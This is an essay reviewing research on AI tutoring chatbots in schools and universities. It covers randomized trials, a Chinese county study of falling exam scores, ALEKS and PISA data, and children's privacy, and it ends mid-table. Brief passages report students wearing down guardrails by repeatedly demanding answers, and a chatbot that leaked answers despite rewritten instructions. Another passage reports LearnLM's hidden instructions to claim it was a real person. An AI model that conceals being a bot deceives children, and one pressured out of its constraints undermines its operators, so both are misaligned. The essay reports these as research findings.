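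Before each reply, the software gave the chatbot the question, the wrong option the student had chosen, the misconception that usually leads to it, and the correct working. A chatbot without the correct solution can coach a student toward a wrong answer. That risk is smaller with newer models, but a teacher's knowledge of common mistakes can still help newer models ask about the student's likely misconception.

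Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and types the equation into a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides, adds 12, and gives the answer x = 17. She copies the lines and finishes in 20 seconds.

A tutoring chatbot asks her what she would do first. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, because she has multiplied only the x by 3. The chatbot asks what else is inside the bracket, and whether the 3 applies to that too. She corrects the line, solves the equation herself, and puts 17 back into it to check that both sides come to 39. This takes five minutes, but she has found and fixed her mistake, whereas the general-purpose chatbot would have given her the same answer whether or not she understood brackets.

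A tired student, though, can answer every question with "I don't know, just tell me." A model usually follows its hidden instructions, but a persistent student can often get it to break them. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, describe a chatbot for a university course on mathematical proof that asked guiding questions at first, but gave the solution if a student kept typing "Give me the answer." The researchers knew this and chose not to prevent it. They also built a second tool that marked the weak points in a student's written proof. It was harder to get around because students couldn't chat with it to ask for the answer.

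In a randomized trial with 148 students in the course, those with the two tools averaged 99.6 percent on homework, and those without them averaged 96.6 percent. The two groups' exam scores didn't differ significantly.

Students can also get around a tutoring chatbot's guardrails by opening ChatGPT in another tab, which is tempting when ChatGPT gives an answer in 20 seconds and the tutor takes five minutes.

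### A tutor behind the chatbot in Britain

The strictest guardrail is a person who reads each of the chatbot's messages before the student does. Google and Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform used in British schools, tried this in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The chatbot was LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching.

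The students' classes already used Eedi for an hour a week. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform gave her help and then asked the same question again. Ninety-one students, chosen at random, got a hint written in advance for the wrong option they had picked. The other 74 got chat sessions. The platform randomly assigned each session to a human tutor who either wrote the messages alone or checked and edited drafts from LearnLM. The students' screens looked the same either way.

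| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. Random guessing would produce a score of 25 percent. Students in LearnLM sessions scored 10 points higher than those with hints, and the researchers were almost certain this difference was real. Their 5.5-point lead over students with human tutors is less certain. The true difference could plausibly range from 12.4 points in LearnLM's favor to 1.4 points against it.

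Still, that result comes from one multiple-choice question on a closely related topic. Because students switched between human and LearnLM sessions, the trial also couldn't show how weeks of LearnLM alone would affect a student's mathematics.

The tutors' edits suggest what might happen if LearnLM worked unsupervised. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit, given for 44 percent of them, was to avoid frustrating the student. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor described a typical child's reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Without a tutor, LearnLM would have sent those messages, and some students would presumably have stopped trying.

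The hidden instructions also required LearnLM to conceal that it was a bot. One sample reply to a rude student was "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" This was partly true because a qualified teacher approved every message. The researchers had also told students beforehand that tutors might use AI. If a school kept those instructions but removed the human tutors, it would be lying to children.

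### Half of the mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and the education organization Fab AI, reports a much larger trial in which no tutors checked the messages. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers chose half the classrooms at random to use Guided Learning, a Gemini setting that leads students through a problem with questions. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

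For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers in the Gemini classrooms were supposed to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs sharing a device, led a class discussion and summed up. They also wrote the opening prompts for students to type. Google locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning so they couldn't switch to ordinary Gemini.

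An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and gave the mathematics tests before and after. Over eight weeks, students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 SD more than the others, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is so high because the benchmark puts a normal year's progress in a poorer country at only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

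The Gemini classrooms happened to start behind, and the 0.26 SD gain adjusts for this. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.22 SD, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal and sensible, so the lower figure doesn't discredit the result, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is with only 48 classrooms.

The gain came entirely from eighth grade, where it was about 0.35 SD. Seventh graders with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it. Only 16 of the classrooms were in seventh grade, so this difference may come from a few unusual classes, but it is relevant to any school considering Guided Learning for its 13-year-olds. The breakdown by grade appears only in the appendix.

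Stronger students also gained more. The report's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above the average, but only about 0.05 SD for one who started one SD below it. Children who had fallen behind therefore benefited least in this trial, although supporters often present chatbots as tutors for them. Google acknowledges this and suspects that low motivation and weak reading and computer skills held them back.

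In the first week, students were mainly trying to get solutions in 25 percent of conversations. By the third week, this had fallen to about 3 percent. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2 percent of its messages. These figures are approximate because Google used another Gemini model to classify the conversations, but they suggest that students stop asking for answers when they rarely get them.

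The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the other changes in the Gemini classrooms. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, and many taught both kinds of class, so better teachers are an unlikely explanation. But only the Gemini classes got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and had lessons planned in four steps. Teachers said students rushed to class for the Gemini sessions, and some of that excitement might fade in a second year. The report says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

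### Extra English lessons in Nigeria

Google's report cites a World Bank study from Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that AI can support students effectively. According to Contractor and Reyes, teachers guided students through sessions with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English classes. Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot, so the teachers had to supply much of the guidance that Google built into Guided Learning.

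The after-school setting makes the study harder to apply to ordinary lessons. Students who stay late get extra English teaching as well as a chatbot, so the extra teaching may explain much of any advantage over classmates who went home. But in Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced ordinary mathematics teaching, so extra lesson time can't explain the gain.

### A university tutor that few students opened

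The most discouraging result for a course-based AI tutor comes from a study of adults. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. Half the instructors added an assistant to their course websites. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on readings and other materials the instructor had chosen.

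When the researchers compared sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant finished with grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD. Among students whose parents hadn't gone to college, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large as among other students.

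However, this was hardly a test of guardrails. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and that only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

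Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant lowered grades at all. Only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever used it, and roughly 40 percent of those used it only once. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average to lower the whole group's average by 0.37 SD. A loss that size would drop an average student into the bottom 1 percent.

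*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a pseudonymous critic's account of the trial, reports that grades fell even among students who never opened the assistant, perhaps because an official assistant made AI in general seem more acceptable. Students who took it as permission to use ChatGPT might well have learned less. But with only 15 instructors on each side, differences in how they graded or used their course websites could also have produced part of the gap. Final grades also usually reflect homework and participation, not just learning. The trial is a good reason not to assume that an AI tutor is harmless, but it is weak evidence that this one did so much damage.

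### When instructors designed the AI

In November 2026, Li, Bray and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Their coauthors included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish trial. The new trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their own students, and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term.

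The instructors built coaches that questioned students about their reasoning in 19 classes, and tutors for practice and exam preparation in 18. In eight, students interviewed characters played by AI, such as people with a stake in a business decision. Most instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their thinking before they could see an answer. This didn't always work. One professor rewrote the hidden instructions several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions."

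The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, typically in person and on paper. Compared with earlier terms, results improved by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) more in classes with AI than in classes still waiting for it, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Treating each class as a single result gives a difference of 0.26 SD. The researchers found no clear change in engagement or in how students rated their courses.

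The researchers credit the instructors' freedom to design and revise the tools. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it because no class received a standard chatbot for comparison. Instructors who spend weeks thinking about where their students go wrong may also teach better. If they wrote their own exams, as university teachers usually do, the AI practice questions may have resembled the exam questions. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding classes whose exams had changed meaningfully.

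These instructors had technical support from the research team. A sixth-grade teacher with five classes a day is unlikely to get that support and may not have time to use it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Adults were directly involved in the school programs that had encouraging results, while at Maryland most instructors left the assistant on its default setting. But none of these trials compared the same chatbot with and without supervision. A research brief described in Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* found that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement. An adult in the room can make sure students use the chatbot, but that doesn't help much if the chatbot teaches badly.

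Students use a chatbot much more when teachers assign it than when they merely offer it. In Sierra Leone, where it was part of the lesson, 69 percent of students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. Temple University (2026) described a small study of a publisher's AI tutor in an economics course, in which the 32 students took it up quickly and then largely lost interest. Those who asked for more hints made more attempts at each question but didn't get higher exam scores.

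*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial. The study covered 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website where teachers choose the problems and an AI tutor helps with them. About half solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. But only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for school software.

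The Goblins study wasn't randomized, so the students who practiced more may have been more motivated to begin with. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) makes the same point about trials of an AI science tutor in British schools, where each additional question a student answered was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test. When a company reports results only for students who used its product as recommended, those results mostly reflect the kind of student who does so rather than the effect of the product.

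Assigning a chatbot isn't enough either if students can click through the work. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested AI help within computer-based mathematics practice. Results on a delayed test were most encouraging when students also had to get three problems in a row right before moving on. Even then, the gains were only borderline statistically significant.

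The effect on learning also depends on what the chatbot replaces. At Maryland, students with access to the assistant participated less in the quizzes and discussions their instructors had set, which would hurt their learning if those activities taught them more than the assistant did. In the 19-university trial, measured engagement stayed about the same, so the AI may have added to students' work instead of replacing it. Many of the instructors wanted to give students help in the evenings, when no teaching assistant was available.

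The hardest condition to copy from the school trials may be keeping students away from an unrestricted chatbot. Google did this in Sierra Leone by locking the accounts and having students work on shared devices during lessons. But a student doing homework can get annoyed with Estonia's version of ChatGPT, which asks students questions, and switch to the ordinary one. The trials therefore support using a tutoring chatbot in class much more than using it for homework.

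Stronger restrictions aren't always better for students who want to learn, though. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that free access to the chatbot worked better than restricted access in the German experiment where university students learned more economics with a chatbot than with only a textbook. These were adults who earned rewards for doing well on the exam and had little else to do in the laboratory. A 14-year-old with five other assignments has more reason to take shortcuts, so the result doesn't justify dropping guardrails in schools. But it suggests that an overly strict tutor could hold back a motivated student, much as LearnLM's constant questions annoyed students who already understood.

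### Companies that test their own products

Google was involved in both of the favorable school trials of its tutors. Google and Eedi ran the British trial of Google's model on Eedi's platform, and a committee at Google DeepMind gave ethical approval in what the report calls an independent review. Several foundations, including the Rockefeller and Walton Family foundations, fund Eedi's research. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the trial in Sierra Leone. A Google employee led the writing of the report. Critics can fairly object that a company with a chatbot to sell shouldn't be evaluating it.

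Google's best reply is the design of the Sierra Leone trial. Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini, and Fab AI led the evaluation. The researchers also registered their plan in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of trials, which makes it harder to change what is being tested after seeing the results. They dropped the planned analysis by mathematics topic and altered the one by grade, but they reported both changes. They also published two findings that don't help to sell Gemini, the seventh-grade loss and the larger gains for stronger students.

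These safeguards help make the numbers reliable, but they do less to stop Google from presenting them selectively. The summary of the Sierra Leone report leaves out the seventh-grade result but includes a higher estimate of 0.38 SD for students who completed the full 12 hours. The summary of the British report gives LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors without adding that the true difference could be zero. Both omissions make the chatbot look better, and many officials will read only the summary.

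A company can also run several trials and publicize only the one with the best results. Google says the Sierra Leone trial is the first of a series in several countries and that it will release reports as the trials progress. If it registers them all, outsiders can tell if a report is missing.

Schools can also test a chatbot before adopting it widely. Barshay reports that Maryland's provost asked Liu to study the university's assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. The university had built the assistant itself and presumably hoped it would work, but the provost co-wrote the paper reporting that grades fell.

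## What months of ordinary use do to exam scores

In the school trials, which lasted about eight weeks at most, adults chose the chatbot and decided when students would use it. Outside trials, teenagers pick their own app, use it mostly at home and keep using it for months. Two large sets of results published in 2026 cover that kind of use. In one Chinese county, exam scores dropped steeply after students took up AI. In PISA 2025, the score gaps between students who use chatbots and those who don't are much smaller, and for some kinds of use they disappear.

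### Exam records from one county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The county has more than a million people, an annual output of just under $6,000 per person, and classes of 50 to 60 students. The sample includes 90 percent of the county's secondary students and mainly leaves out those in remote rural areas.

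The local education bureau supplied scores from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. The exam results covered 30 months, starting in September 2022, though only ninth and twelfth graders had records going back that far. Students downloaded and submitted their homework through an online platform that recorded the times, so the researchers could estimate how long each assignment took.

In late June 2025, the bureau surveyed the students about whether and when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration date in their apps before answering. Almost nobody had used AI in 2022, but about 80 percent had by June 2025, with the fastest growth after September 2024. Their favorites included Doubao and DeepSeek, general-purpose chatbots from Chinese companies. The students chose these apps themselves, so we can't learn from the study how well a chatbot supplied by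 a school would work.

### How difference-in-differences works

Chance didn't decide who used AI, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change.

Suppose that students who start using AI in October average 75 points on the September exam and 66 the following March, while students who never use AI average 73 and 70. The AI users' average falls by 9 points, but part of that drop may be due to a harder March exam. A difference-in-differences comparison therefore subtracts the other group's 3-point drop, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 6 points. Comparing only the March scores would give a loss of 4 points, because it would ignore the AI users' 2-point lead in September.

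Strömberg and colleagues did this separately for the students who started in each month, comparing each group with students who still hadn't started by June 2025, and then averaged the results.

The method assumes that without AI, the users in the example would have lost 3 points like everyone else, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Suppose many of them also had a parent leave in October to work in another city, and would have lost 6 points anyway. Then AI lowered their scores by only 3 points.

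In this county, the exam scores of students who later took up AI had moved together with those of students who never did. In the months before the first group started using AI, the two groups' average scores were within about 0.2 percent of each other. The groups also differed little in sex, family income and starting scores. This makes the comparison much better than a simple correlation, though it can't rule out the effect of something else that changed for students at about the time they started.

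### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The researchers express each score as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI. The time students took per assignment had fallen by about 30 percent, from 64 minutes to 45. The exam loss grew for about six months and then leveled off.

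Teachers wrote the monthly exams themselves and might have made them easier as their classes got weaker. So the researchers also looked at countywide exams, in which different schools gave the same questions, and found a loss of about 23 percent.

Two entrance exams matter far more to the students. The Zhongkao, at the end of ninth grade, determines which high school they attend, and the Gaokao, at the end of twelfth, determines which college. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24 percent lower on the Zhongkao and 18 percent lower on the Gaokao.

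Relatively few students had started that early. Across all the AI users who took the entrance exams in June 2025, the average loss was about 7 percent on each exam. Riley obscures this difference by describing the early starters' losses of 24 and 18 percent as a drop in "overall student performance."

The smaller average makes sense if AI harms learning gradually. The entrance exams cover several years of material, and a student who downloaded DeepSeek in January 2025 had already learned most of it without AI. If the harm does build up gradually, a trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of it. But the evidence here is weaker than for the monthly exams because students take each entrance exam only once. The researchers therefore couldn't check whether users' and non-users' scores on it had followed the same trend before the users started using AI, and they had to use earlier monthly exams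 as the baseline.

Adults could easily have missed the decline in exam scores. Homework was getting better, and each teacher saw only one subject, where some students' scores drop by 20 percent for ordinary reasons. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4 percent by June 2024, and by 9.9 percent a year later, after most students had started using it.

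### Who lost the most

Here are the estimated losses on the monthly exams six to ten months after students started using AI:

| Students | Change in exam scores |
|---|---|
| All AI users | −20% |
| Grades 7–9 | −24% |
| Grades 10–12 | −17% |
| Girls | −18% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Top third before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third before AI | −16% |
| Use AI up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| Use AI 5 hours a week or more | −30% |

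Teachers said older students had more supervised work and used AI with more restraint, which may be why they lost less. Boys reported spending more time with AI, and adjusting for that removes most of the gap between boys and girls.

The larger loss among strong students is more surprising, because in the programming experiments that Microsoft's researchers reviewed, AI did the most harm to students who knew the least. In the Chinese county, AI seems to have narrowed the gap by lowering strong students' scores more than weak students' scores. Perhaps strong students had been learning more from their homework and so lost more by skipping it.

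The loss for heavy users is consistent with AI causing harm, but students reported their hours only once, at the end. Some of the heaviest users may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind.

Scores fell by about 27 percent in social science subjects such as politics and geography, 22 percent in science and mathematics, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. This pattern is odd because 66 percent of students said they used AI for mathematics and 55 percent for English, but only 30 to 40 percent said so for each of the other subjects. At most about half of the AI users said they used it for geography, so if only those students' geography scores had fallen, they would have had to fall by more than half to produce the average drop. Students may have underreported their use. They may also have stopped working as hard in every subject, whether or not AI did the homework,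 in which case AI may not be the only cause.

### How many students had AI do their homework

The researchers never saw what students typed, so they used time stamps to look for signs that students had outsourced their homework to AI. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes, got very high homework scores and then did very badly on exams.

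Strömberg and colleagues count a student as outsourcing homework if she averages less than 50 minutes on it, and as fully outsourcing it if she averages less than 45. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent were below the first cutoff and 50 percent below the second. These shares apply only to the more experienced AI users, not to all the county's students.

The cutoffs are a reasonable guess about behavior, since a student who finished quickly because a chatbot explained the method well should have done well on the exam. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework did worst on the exams. For everyone else, good homework still predicted good exam results. A teacher in this county could therefore no longer tell from homework marks which students were learning.

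### The students who kept up their study time

About one in five of the longer-term users spent as long on homework as non-users did. Their exam scores were about the same as those of non-users, but their homework scores were higher, which suggests that they did use AI for homework. Their scores before they started using AI had been close to average, so they don't seem to have been unusually able.

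*The Economist*, whose charts made the study famous in August, concluded from this group that AI can help learning "but only for those who use the technology intelligently," according to Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026). The blogger Miller (2026) draws on the same group in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable* to argue that students can use AI without taking shortcuts.

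Riley replies that comparing only students who study for the same time leaves out the main harm, because AI cut the study time. Skipping school could look harmless in the same way if we looked only at truants who made up every lesson. He also points out that the students who kept up their hours did not score measurably better on exams than students who had never used AI. Their results therefore give little support to *The Economist*'s claim that AI can help.

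Riley is right about what a school should expect if it leaves teenagers alone with a general-purpose chatbot. Six months after starting, no AI user in the county spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment, although some students without AI did. But the results of AI users who kept up their study time are evidence against his broader view that a chatbot is not a learning tool. If AI damaged learning even when students did the work, these students would have done worse than non-users, and they did not. At Middlebury, where Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, students with AI learned more than those without it.

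A school may not be able to solve the problem by requiring an hour of homework. Students who kept up their hours may have had stricter parents, or may have known more about how to learn with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues warn that if the reason is knowledge, making the other students spend longer on homework may not help.

### Is the loss really that large?

The 20 percent fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" for education research. He compares it with the trial of after-school English lessons in Nigeria, which raised scores by 0.31 SD and is considered a success.

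Part of the explanation is that averaging a student's scores over seven to nine subjects partly cancels out her good and bad results. Students' averages are therefore closer together than their scores in any one subject, so a drop of a given number of points equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, which is still enough to take the median student down to about the 20th percentile.

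Strömberg and colleagues also note that the Turkish trial found a loss of 17 percent, close to their own 20 percent. But Turkish scores were so low that 17 percent was only about 0.2 standard deviations. In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics was about four times as large.

It is also large for the amount of work students skipped. They spent 42 to 44 hours a week on lessons and main homework assignments, and AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 of those hours, or 5 to 6 percent. The researchers suggest that practice teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, that students who skip it also get less out of the next lesson, and that students probably had AI do other schoolwork too. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers couldn't measure how much each contributed.

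Demombynes suggests that something else may have both lowered students' scores and led them to use AI. Many Chinese children see their results drop when their parents move away for work, and a child without a parent at home might well turn to a chatbot for help. The researchers answer that only five students in the whole sample had their exam averages fall by 20 percent without using AI. That makes it very unlikely that family trouble or illness explains the whole loss, though it could explain some of it, as Demombynes says.

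Henkel (2026) mentions other limits in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* Students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The family records also look doubtful, because they put about half of the households' incomes below 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month in a county with economic output of nearly $500 a month per person. If those figures are wrong, the similar incomes of users and non-users are weaker evidence that the two groups were comparable.

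### Starting dates before ChatGPT

The researchers found that the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. The loss shrank by roughly the same amount among students who had started in October 2022, so the change wasn't just due to different kinds of students taking up AI. The researchers suggest that students or teachers were adapting. That would be good news, although a 16 percent loss is still severe.

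The estimate for early 2023 depends on students who say they started in September or October 2022. However, OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30, 2022, and Doubao came out in August 2023. The paper mentions that some students used VPN software to get around China's ban on GPT, but they couldn't have reached ChatGPT before its release. A few people were already using older text generators, but it's hard to believe that many schoolchildren in this county were among them.

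If these students misremembered the month they started, their scores shouldn't have fallen until they actually did start. Yet the researchers estimate that scores had already fallen by about a quarter in early 2023. So either the dates or the comparison for the earliest users is probably wrong, and the apparent improvement from 25 to 16 percent is not very reliable. The entrance exam losses of 24 and 18 percent also depend on early users, since the students in those estimates must have started by June 2023. The main estimate of 20 percent is less affected because most students started much later.

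The study is good evidence that heavy, unsupervised use of a general-purpose chatbot lowered exam scores in this county. The Turkish trial also found harm, and it could rule out explanations like absent parents. But we can't assume that teenagers elsewhere will lose 20 percent until researchers find similar results in other places.

### What American mathematics software recorded

A study from the United States offers a partial check that doesn't depend on students' memories. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics program that students use from fifth grade through college. Some of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

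They also used difference-in-differences, but compared types of problem instead of types of student. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to outsource because she has to read a picture and move things around on the screen. If students were getting faster for a reason other than chatbots, such as better software, they should have sped up on both types of problem.

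In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 27 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle schoolers, while fifth graders showed no detectable change. On college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when the test was unsupervised.

To see whether students had learned less, the researchers looked at supervised placement tests, which only college students took. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, though the true drop could plausibly be from 2 to 44 percent. A 25 percent drop in the odds would lower a student's chance of being right from 80 percent to 75 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a reprint of a column by Jill Barshay, reports a much larger fall,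 from about 80 percent to 60 percent. On unsupervised tests, the researchers found that the odds of a right answer rose by 85 percent.

The researchers couldn't see whether students were using AI, but it is hard to think of another reason for them to rush only through the problems that a chatbot can easily solve, and only when nobody is watching. The study therefore supports the Chinese finding that many teenagers outsource homework, but it doesn't confirm the size of the exam losses, because it didn't test schoolchildren's learning. On ALEKS, the shortcut was mainly a habit of older students rather than fifth graders, although much of the public worry is about young children. Older students usually have more freedom to use a phone or laptop alone, so the pattern could change as more ten-year-olds get their own chatbots.

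### What PISA found about chatbot users

PISA is much broader than either study. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the test in 2025 and answered questions about how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. On average across OECD countries, 46 percent used one at least weekly to help them learn, and about one in five used AI almost every day. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that 86 percent had used a chatbot for at least one of the four purposes on the questionnaire.

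Three of those purposes were summarizing a text the student had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, and drafting written work. Students who didn't use AI for these tasks scored about 20 points higher in science than students who did. The OECD equates 20 points with roughly a year of schooling. The gap is also about 0.2 SD, far smaller than the losses in the Chinese county.

The fourth purpose was "to help me learn." After the OECD adjusted for family background, students who did this weekly scored about as well as those who never did. Students who did it almost every day scored lower, but so did those who did it once or twice a month or less.

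The wording is vague enough to cover very different habits. A student who says she asks a chatbot to help her learn may be having it test her on the periodic table or copying its answers. Having a chatbot summarize a chapter is more clearly a way to avoid reading it.

Lessons about AI were associated with slightly better results, but the lessons may not be the reason. About six in ten students said that teachers had asked them to assess the quality of information from AI. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less or not at all. But richer students were more likely to get such lessons. According to a note in the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA results, lessons on assessing AI's output had no clear link with science scores on average after accounting for the background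 of students and schools.

### Why the gap doesn't show cause

PISA did not find that AI caused students' skills to decline. Hong begins by writing that PISA found AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills," but later quotes the OECD's warning that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact."

PISA surveys each student only once, so its analysts can't tell whether AI use or low scores came first. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT to summarize a chapter because she finds it too hard to read would probably have done badly on a science test anyway.

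Family income doesn't explain the gap in any obvious way. Students who never use AI for schoolwork tend to be poorer than those who do, so we would expect them to score lower, not higher. But students who don't use AI for the specific tasks are more likely to ask for help when they need it than those who use it occasionally, and students with that habit might well have done better even if chatbots didn't exist.

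The scores also don't fall steadily as use rises. For summarizing and research, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used it twice a year or less. If each use did a little harm, the more frequent users should have done worse. Moderate use may help a little, or well-organized students may be more likely to use AI moderately. We can't tell from the PISA data which explanation is right.

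Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork less often than students in Singapore and South Korea, but all four countries are among the top performers.

### Chatbots and the fall in reading scores

Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and they fell particularly fast in the last three years. This makes chatbots an obvious possible cause, especially since the OECD found that students had got worse at comparing sources and evaluating information.

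But chatbots became available to the public only in late 2022, so they can't have caused anything that happened in the first seven of those ten years. Hong notes that PISA scores in reading, mathematics and science have been dropping since long before then. The share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic and its school closures.

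Chatbots could still have contributed to the steep fall in scores since 2022. Students reported spending 11 percent less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022, which could mean that many were having chatbots do it or that teachers were setting less. Among other changes, more students now spend over an hour a day on social media, and the OECD cannot determine how much each change contributed to the fall.

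PISA scores do suggest that losses as large as those on the Chinese monthly exams can't be typical. If the 46 percent of students who use a chatbot weekly to help them learn had each lost 0.84 SD in mathematics, or about 84 points, the OECD average would have fallen by nearly 40 points. It fell by 22 over the whole decade, and part of that drop came before chatbots. The comparison isn't perfect, since PISA tests skills students build up over years, and losses on the Chinese entrance exams took much longer to appear than on the monthly ones. An average loss like the 7 percent on the entrance exams would be harder to spot in PISA scores.

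The Chinese study followed the same students before and after they started using AI, so it provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only one county. PISA covers students in 91 places and can show how common chatbot use is, but not how it affects them. Its questions also reveal little about who supplied the chatbot. A student who practices with her school's tutoring chatbot in class and one who has ChatGPT write her essays at home could both truthfully report using AI once or twice a week.

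## Children's data and consent

A student's privacy depends heavily on who supplied the chatbot. If a 14-year-old asks Gemini about the French Revolution from her school account and again from her personal one, she will get much the same answer, but Google promises to handle the two conversations differently.

### What a chatbot can learn about a student

OpenAI's (2025) privacy agreement for American schools defines student data to include a student's name, contact details, demographic information and anything she types into the chat box. The chat box sets a chatbot apart from older school software. A gradebook program records that a student missed three days, but it doesn't prompt her to explain why. She might tell a chatbot about her parents' fights when she wants help with an essay on family, or about her panic attacks when she is preparing for an oral exam.

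Removing a student's name may not be enough to hide her identity. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, imagines three uploads to an AI tool. In the first, a teacher shares reading lessons for different groups, including one for a type of dyslexia. The second is a student's essay that shows signs of that dyslexia and describes a family fight on vacation in Maine. In the third, another teacher asks for help writing a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Combined, the uploads could reveal the child's identity, her disability and her parents' divorce. Studies have found that current AI models are often good at connecting details in this way, though none of the studies used student data.

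Students' conversations go to the company's servers and sometimes to its subcontractors, and the school may also be able to read them. Microsoft logs what students type into Copilot Chat from a school account and the replies they get, and lets the school's IT staff search the logs. That could help a student in danger, but she may not realize that her school can see what she writes. When Copilot searches the web, it sends a few words based on her question to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft doesn't link those words to her account, but it handles them under different terms from the chat.

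### The same chatbot under two sets of terms

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers personal accounts, and a separate privacy page from Google covers schools and businesses. As of May 2026, the main differences were these:

| | Personal Gemini account | School Gemini account |
|---|---|---|
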